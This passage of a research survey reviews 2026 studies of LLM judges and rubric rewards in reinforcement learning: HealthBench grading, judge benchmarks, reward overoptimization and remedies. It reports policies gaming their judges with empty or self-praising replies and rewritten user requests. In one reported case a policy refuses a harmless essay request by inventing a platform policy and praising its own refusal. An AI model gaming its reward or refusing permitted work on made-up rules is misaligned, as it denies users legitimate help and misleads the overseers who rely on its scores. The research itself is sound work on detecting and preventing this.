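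Each criterion has positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 marks whether the answer meets it. HealthBench adds the points for the criteria met and divides by the total positive points available. The reply about the paracetamol tablets would score 7/10, or 3/10 if it also advised vomiting. For answers to the same prompt, this formula differs from the earlier one only in scale, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either. But average scores across prompts can't be compared directly between the two formulas.

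To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark a sample of answers against the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 marks. Agreement is measured by macro F1, which averages how well a judge identifies "met" and "not met" criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

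Matching a physician is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5 percent of the cases. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations with more context might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but most of it remains unexplained. The comparison also covers only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 marks the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

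The way a criterion groups its requirements can also change the score. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' chats, has many criteria that an answer meets by doing "at least one of the following". If such a criterion is worth 6 points and lists three items, an answer with one item gets all 6. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split these criteria into equally weighted items, which would give the same answer 2 points. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and grader. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers now got partial credit.

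The ranking of the six models Dixit and Hosseini compared did not change, so the grouping matters little for a leaderboard of this kind. It matters more in training, because under "at least one of the following" a policy gets no extra reward for adding a second item. The physician may have intended that, and Dixit and Hosseini leave it to clinicians to decide which version measures quality better.

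### Marking the long outputs of agents

AI agents can produce tens of thousands of words, and the evidence for a single criterion may be scattered throughout. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which tests judges on such outputs. Each of its 2,458 items has an output, one criterion and a human label. Of these, 1,615 come from research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 come from records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4 percent before resolving their disagreements.

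The best judges did about as well as people. On a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on the reports and the human annotators averaged 94.5. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and people 90.5. Cheaper judges fell further behind on the longer outputs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9 on the reports and 77.1 on the coding records.

Some judges accepted partial evidence as proof that an output met the whole criterion, and some demanded things the criterion did not require. In an example the researchers condensed from a real case, a coding agent has secret instructions never to reveal passwords or mention this rule. A user asks for a payment key, and the agent refuses, citing the rule. The criterion is whether the agent avoids disclosing its instructions. The judge passes the answer because the agent kept the key secret, even though it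 disclosed the rule.

Asking about several criteria in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. With four or five criteria per call, every judge tested did worse on the coding records, often by more than ten points. The effect on the shorter reports was small and mixed. Taking a majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, but further votes added little. A stricter prompt improved Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on the coding records and made Kimi K2.6 worse by 9.2, so developers need to test a prompt on the judge they plan to use.

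These scores probably overstate the judges' performance somewhat, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and criteria that combined several independent conditions. Combined conditions are a common source of false credits in training.

### Training against a weak and a strong judge

RuVerBench measures judges on fixed outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a policy is trained on the judge's marks, and distinguished two failures. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, such as asking about the tablets when the reply never did. Or the judge can mark every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. If the reply to the parent also invented a home antidote, it would lose no marks, because no criterion in the rubric covers that.

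Each run trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with model-written rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9 percent of medical marks and 75.8 percent of science marks, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92 percent in both fields. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel majority did not on 10.3 percent of medical marks and 19.8 percent of science marks, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

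With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On the medical prompts, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. To find out where the extra training reward came from, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had newly credited:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

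| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three panel judges rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited weight. The true share of false credit may be higher, because a credit counted as false only if the panel rejected it unanimously. Some of the rise in this share may be due to chance, because answers vary between checkpoints and some criteria gain or lose credit as a result. Once the policy has stopped improving, these chance credits make up a larger share of new credits, even if the policy has learned no new way to mislead the judge. Chance would not explain why the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off.

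Larger policies also had this problem. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the exploitation rate started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader (GPT-4.1), showed a milder version of the same divergence. The policy trained against the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain and ended at 27.7, still above its starting score. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 percent and ended at 31.6. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

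The false credits fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with invented examples:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0 percent).** The criterion requires a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose.
- **Unstated content (34.6 percent).** The criterion requires the answer to explain why the patient should see a doctor, and the answer only says to see one.
- **Loose matches (29.4 percent).** The criterion requires a warning against mixing a drug with alcohol, and the answer discusses side effects in general.

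GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of both judges' totals, and those shares changed little during training. Language models also sorted the errors. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 cases, and a smaller model assigned it to a group.

### A signal for when to stop

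Checking every criterion with three frontier judges is expensive, and the training reward gives no warning when it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a stopping signal in the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

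Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that, without the rubric, the policy has become more likely to write the answers it would write with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked, coming closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it gave no reason to stop earlier. In medical runs with the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 for stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference is small, but measuring the gap doesn't require an outside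 judge.

The signal works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can read. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. The signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it treats answers that follow the rubric as the target. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though other judges had by then come to prefer the untrained model.

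### When the rubric omits what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge with answers from the base model, the same model before this training. The three panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4 percent when they compared the same answers without it.

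The same kind of conflict appears on individual prompts. On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner both with and without a rubric. On 304 of these, the majority preferred the trained model when using a rubric and the base model when not using one. The two verdicts matched on only 120.

Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows how the average ratings changed with training, including a repeat of the test on HealthBench.

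| Quality | RubricHub medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Although the reward formula allows negative weights, none of the criteria in these datasets had one. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

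Safety disclaimers increased the most. The trained policy met 60.4 percent of the criteria that required one, up from 25.6 percent. The rubric-free safety rating fell slightly, although a developer who measured safety by these criteria would have reported a large improvement.

Longer answers contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with how many "include" criteria an answer met. The policy may therefore have made more mistakes because it said more, while staying about as accurate per claim as before. The extra mistakes still matter to a patient who acts on one, but making more claims at the same accuracy is different from forgetting medical facts.

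Quality still fell with a stronger judge, but by less. According to one panel judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges chose the base model in about 57 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. HealthBench gives 22.5 percent of its weight to avoiding faults, which fits the explanation, but its rubrics also differ in other ways. For example, physicians wrote them.

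Longer answers can raise rubric scores outside reinforcement learning too. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on medical examples. One of them, Apertus-70B, gained 10.0 points on HealthBench while its answers grew by more than half. Adjusting for length reduced that gain to 4.6 points and turned EuroLLM-22B's gain of 3.5 points into a loss of 3.3. Such an adjustment can also remove real improvements.

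### Which verdict deserves trust

The same three models gave both verdicts on the medical policy, so choosing the better judge can't settle the conflict. They had different instructions for each verdict, and each set favoured one side. The rubric rewarded coverage. The rubric-free prompt told the judges to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one. It rated conciseness and relevance separately, so extra material could lower an answer's score twice, and it based the factual score on the number of errors, which tends to grow with length. This prompt may account for a good deal of the base model's lead.

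Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on marking criteria. They did not have clinicians compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. The best evidence on whether rubric-free judges agree with clinicians comes from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, who used 576 pairs of answers on which all the clinicians had agreed. The majority vote of three open models matched the clinicians on 74.8 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.564. The researchers prompted the judges to say only which answer was better. With that prompt, the judges preferred the fine-tuned Apertus-70B to its base 89.7 percent of the time, even though its HealthBench answers were much longer than the base's. Rubric-free comparisons therefore do not always favour the model with shorter answers, and the wording of the prompt may matter a great deal.

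Agreement on safety was much lower. When one of the three judges compared answers on safety alone, its kappa with the clinicians was 0.311, close to the 0.306 between two clinicians. A 0.15-point drop in a rubric-free safety rating is therefore too small to show that the trained policy became less safe.

Clinicians have provided more direct evidence that rubrics miss dangerous errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert a single medical error into an otherwise unchanged answer, without using the rubric to choose the error. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3 percent of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubric score often stayed the same, and in one example an answer with a hundredfold dosing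 error scored the same as the safe original.

Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion stated the fact to check. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6 to 39 percent. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but the authors had to anticipate the errors, and the new criteria also flagged some original answers. Dixit and Hosseini found a similar weakness on HealthBench Professional, where a majority of five judge models classified 89.1 percent of conversations as lacking a criterion that the prompt implied. That figure is less reliable because the models often disagreed about which rubrics were faulty.

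The rubric-based verdict is good evidence that the trained policy covers more of what the rubric lists, but weak evidence that its answers are better, since clinicians have confirmed that serious errors can leave a rubric score unchanged. The rubric-free verdict plausibly indicates a quality problem, and the growth in length supports this without relying on any judge, but the 78.4 percent is not the share of patients who would be worse off. Researchers have since tried repairing rubrics, dropping criteria at random and combining judges. To find out which model gives better medical advice, they would also need clinicians to compare the two sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

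## 2026: What a model learns when a judge is its reward

In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's reward kept rising after a stronger panel's reward had levelled off. Researchers had already seen this pattern with older reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against those smaller models. The smaller models' score (the proxy reward) kept rising, while the large model's score (the gold reward) rose at first and then fell.

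They tested two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. These curves fitted the gold reward:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for different replies have moved from their starting values. α sets how much the policy gains as it begins to move, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

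With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning gives its best result at a distance of about 4.5, where the gain is 1.8. The gain falls to zero at a distance of about 12.2, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. If β is 0.3, the peak moves to about 10.3 and the gain there is 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank as the proxy model grew, so a larger proxy allowed more useful training before the decline.

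Penalising the KL divergence, a common precaution against reward hacking, did not measurably improve the gold reward. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so strictly the curves show two models' scores diverging. Nobody had confirmed the loss of quality by asking people.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool than a reward model that only outputs a number. Liu and colleagues tested this with a similar design. The reference judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to output a score immediately, while others learned to write out their reasoning first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then earning rewards for scores close to its own.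 The researchers then used the judges to train small policies for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

Training with judges that don't reason led to the familiar reward hacking. Most policies trained with them reached the maximum training reward of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed higher peak scores, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Nor did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tested.

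The results looked much better with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then steeply. The researchers read the replies to find out why.

In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. The model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, replies that it cannot write text "per platform policy". It then adds a line suggesting that the response has ended and a note saying that the response correctly refused the task. Finally, it makes up a policy that forbids exactly this request, including essays of 350 words. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the reply a 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the Llama model's replies and found the same strategy in all of them.

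The judging prompt already included an instruction to rate replies crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores to replies that used it.

The trick also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. It scored only 39.1 percent against o3-mini on the benchmark's harder questions, many of which are about software and mathematics.

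Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder questions, where o3 scored 86.8. This policy rewrote the user's request to include extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, so it favoured the policy's answer. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depends on the starting model. All the judges in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to deceive.

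Invented policies are a particular problem for safety because a safety judge has to reward correct refusals. A chatbot that refused to discuss good habits would get a perfect score on any benchmark that counts refusals as safe, and a judge checking for over-refusal might accept the invented policy as a valid reason.

### Why agreement on a fixed test set was misleading

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement.

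| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

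Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse, while training against the judge with the lowest did not. One reason is distribution shift, since the 738 answers used to measure agreement came from the same collection as the judges' training data, not from policies trained against the judges.

The table also suggests that imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning mattered, since only the judges that had done so trained policies that it continued to rate highly. These judges had probably picked up some of its errors too, so replies that exploited those errors scored well with both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b. The other judges had flaws that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so it marked down replies that exploited them. On this reading, the policies trained by the imitating judges still hacked their reward, but in a way that the reference judge could not detect.

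A rising reference score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially when the reference judge helped train the training judge. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading replies, which any developer can do.

### Adding known biases to a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they choose the bias themselves. The reward is:

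R = J + αb

J is the rubric score from an ordinary judge. A second judge checks only for one chosen feature and sets b to 1 if the reply has it and 0 if not. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The environment records J separately, so the researchers can see whether the policy is improving at the task or only collecting the bonus.

The experiments covered four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a strict format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either general instructions or medical conversations from HealthBench. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. It did not appear with blessings on general instructions or with the strict format on medical conversations, perhaps because the policy almost never produced those features there by chance.

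To explain why some biases took longer to find, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun. They calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful replies / odds of the feature in unsuccessful replies

Suppose 10 of 110 successful replies contain self-praise, which gives odds of 10 to 100, or 0.1. If 20 of 120 unsuccessful replies contain it, the odds are 0.2 and the odds ratio is 0.5. Self-praise is then more common in unsuccessful replies, and the ordinary score trains the policy to avoid it. When the ratio is near 1, the ordinary score has no such effect.

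| Training data | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| General instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical conversations | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

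Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier hacking. This fits the explanation, but there were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common each feature was at the start. The policy might have found a feature early simply because it already used it often. If the explanation is right, the most urgent biases to fix in a safety judge are those towards features that good replies often have, such as a referral to a doctor, because the policy will produce more of them even while learning to do the task properly.

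After finding a bias, the policy seemed to exploit it faster when it could produce the feature more easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the particular words every time, blessings 98.7 percent of the time, self-praise 95 percent and the strict format 66 percent. The format was also the only feature that did not spread rapidly once hacking began, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of the policy's high-scoring replies, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The evidence for this second explanation is thin, since it rests on one slow feature in one dataset.

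The hacking hurt performance on other tests. After training on medical conversations with the ordinary score alone, the policy scored 47.4 on HealthBench. With the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, below its 42.8 before training. Some benchmarks did not show the damage. The policy that learned self-praise from general instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

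Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It can compare early and late replies and run its own calculations, but it has no access to the bonus or the separate scores. The best version estimated the start to within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the other, where the strict format had spread slowly. Two simpler monitors, which assessed each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

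### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

Judges also have unintended flaws. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed that judges comparing an answer with a reference answer often accept replies that contain no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". They made a judge more robust by training it on answers that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong.

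A list of such flaws does not tell a developer which one a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that a policy will first exploit the flaw that earns it the most rewards at the start of training. They call this quantity exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of replies per training step, which was 256 in the experiments. p is how often the starting policy produces a certain kind of empty reply, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly marks that kind of reply "correct".

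In one run, the starting policy claimed that its advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer in 2.13 percent of its replies, and the judge accepted this claim 61 percent of the time. In 0.59 percent of its replies, the policy offered an empty explanation of why the answer was correct, which the judge accepted 90 percent of the time. The exposures are:

Advanced algorithms: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step

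Empty explanation: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewards per step

Measured by exposure, the claim about advanced algorithms was a greater concern than the empty explanation, although testing only the judge would suggest the reverse. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would begin to exploit the claim between steps 44 and 153, and it began at step 60.

Their main experiments consisted of 36 runs with seven judges and 14 kinds of empty reply. The policy learned to exploit an empty reply in 12 runs, and in all 12 the reply it exploited first had the highest exposure. That reply had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs, and it was the one the policy had produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of replies for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure correctly predicted the outcome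 in all six.

A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it in training. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it came from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. Some newer judges are also vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a single opening curly bracket as the correct answer to 84.7 percent of the problems, although it rejected nearly everything else on the list of 14 kinds of reply. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 on more than 1.5 percent of problems.

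When the researchers added a rule that rejected the reply a policy had exploited first, the policy moved to another flaw after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure predicts only which reply a policy exploits first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a reply that the judge accepted more often.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Problems it had solved five to seven times produced none. GRPO's way of calculating advantages largely explains the difference. For a group of eight answers with pass-or-fail rewards, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as:

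A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Here q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts only one of the eight answers, q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. (The 2.65 in the earlier example of the frightened user uses a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.) If it accepts six, q is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. An empty reply that the judge wrongly accepts therefore has more than four times as much influence when the other seven answers fail as when five of them pass.

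In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. An accepted empty reply therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, would reduce this ratio only slightly.

Whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw also depends on how well its honest answers score. If a judge accepts the claim about advanced algorithms 61 percent of the time, the claim scores much better than the policy's average answer to a hard problem. On easy problems it scores no better than an honest attempt, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward it.

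The same arithmetic applies to pass-or-fail rewards from a safety judge, as in the example of the frightened user. Developers might reduce the risk by first fine-tuning the policy on good replies to prompts it usually handles badly, or by checking more of the judge's verdicts on its replies to those prompts. None of the studies here, including the one by Lyu and colleagues, tested either approach.

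The evidence comes from a small policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges' flaws arose naturally, but the researchers had to seed the behaviour that exploited them. Before training, the policy wrote empty replies in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of them. These examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Without seeding, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

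Measuring exposure is also harder outside mathematics. In mathematics, any reply that consists only of a bracket is wrong, so the researchers could easily measure false-positive rates. For safety, people would have to label replies of every suspicious kind, and they might not have thought to look for an invented policy followed by praise for the refusal.

### Four remedies compared

Researchers proposed several remedies in 2026, some with much stronger evidence than others. The table gives one main result for each. The results come from different tasks and models, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

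| Remedy | Without it | With it | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | 1.9% | 67.8% | Known answers to school mathematics problems |
| Rubric dropout | 50.4% | 57.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 marking science answers, late in training |
| Rubric repair | 73.0% | 76.2% | GPT-4.1 comparing answers on Arena-Hard |
| Judge ensemble | 33.9% | 36.4% | GPT-4o-mini marking HealthBench answers |

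**Gradient regularisation** has the firmest evidence because a program checked the answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that a hacked reward is often a sharp peak, where a small change to the policy would make the reward drop. They therefore subtract a penalty from the training objective that grows with the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change:

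objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

A larger γ makes the penalty stronger and favours flatter regions, where the researchers expect the reward to be more accurate.

Researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against a judge of the same size, which was given the correct answers. Without any penalty, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. In a similar run, a smaller policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. A KL penalty brought the larger policy's accuracy to 55.5 percent, and gradient regularisation brought it to 67.8 percent. When a program replaced the judge in checking answers during training, the policy reached 75.7 percent with gradient regularisation, about 8 points higher than with the judge.

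The KL penalty helped here, although it had made no difference for Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, judges, models and training algorithms, so we cannot tell from these results when such a penalty works. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could steer a policy towards a reward that is flat but wrong. An example might be a refusal that earns full marks for almost any request, however the refusal is worded.

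**Rubric dropout** makes the training target less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the answers can still be compared. If a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation, that habit now earns reward only part of the time. If two criteria reward the same thing, dropping each one half the time removes both in only a quarter of steps. A variant that drops similar criteria together worked better in every comparison.

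Every 20 steps, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge than the GPT-4o-mini used in training, score the policy's answers to prompts from another dataset. When no criteria were dropped, Sonnet's score for medical answers peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600. When half the criteria were dropped, it peaked at 69.8 percent and ended near 53 percent.

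Dropout therefore slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have produced a model scoring 67.5 percent, about 10 points above the dropout run's average between steps 400 and 600. Finding that point requires only occasional checks by a stronger judge, though that judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge in this study. Dropout is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. However, the smallest policy gained nothing on medical answers when half the criteria were dropped.

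**Rubric repair** aims to close gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault. Another model then revises the rubric to catch that fault. This cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, and the first model's answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also checks where Paris is.

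On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the repaired rubrics picked the better one 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. The gain on the safety set was smaller, from 89.9 to 91.6 percent. Average accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

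Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, and their advantage held after adjustments for length and style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They compared only the finished policies, and the judge was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had deceived. Mistakes by the model that confirms faults can also enter the repaired rubric. To catch a refusal based on an invented policy, the rubric would have to anticipate such a refusal and the judge would have to detect that the policy was invented.

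**Judge ensembles** use several judges for each reward. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against each of five judges, using the same medical rubrics. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6 to 33.9 percent, a spread about half the size of the improvement that training with the best judge made over the untrained policy. Averaging the ratings of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 30.7 percent, worse than DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

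Ignoring answers on which the judges disagreed strongly helped. If their ratings differed by more than 30 percent of the scale, the method replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so it had no direct effect on training. The method removed about 5 percent of answers this way, which raised the score to 34.7 percent. The best version scored 36.4 percent and also gave more weight to judges that were confident in their ratings. It needed judges whose probabilities were available, so it used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. On multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the best ensemble scored 41.2 percent and the best single judge scored 40.6 percent.

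Discarding examples on which judges disagree can't remove an error that all the judges make. The Llama policy's refusals contained invented rules and self-praise, which persuaded its small training judge as well as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. An ensemble of those three might well have agreed that the refusals were excellent and kept them in the training data.

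## 2026: Rewarding moral argument

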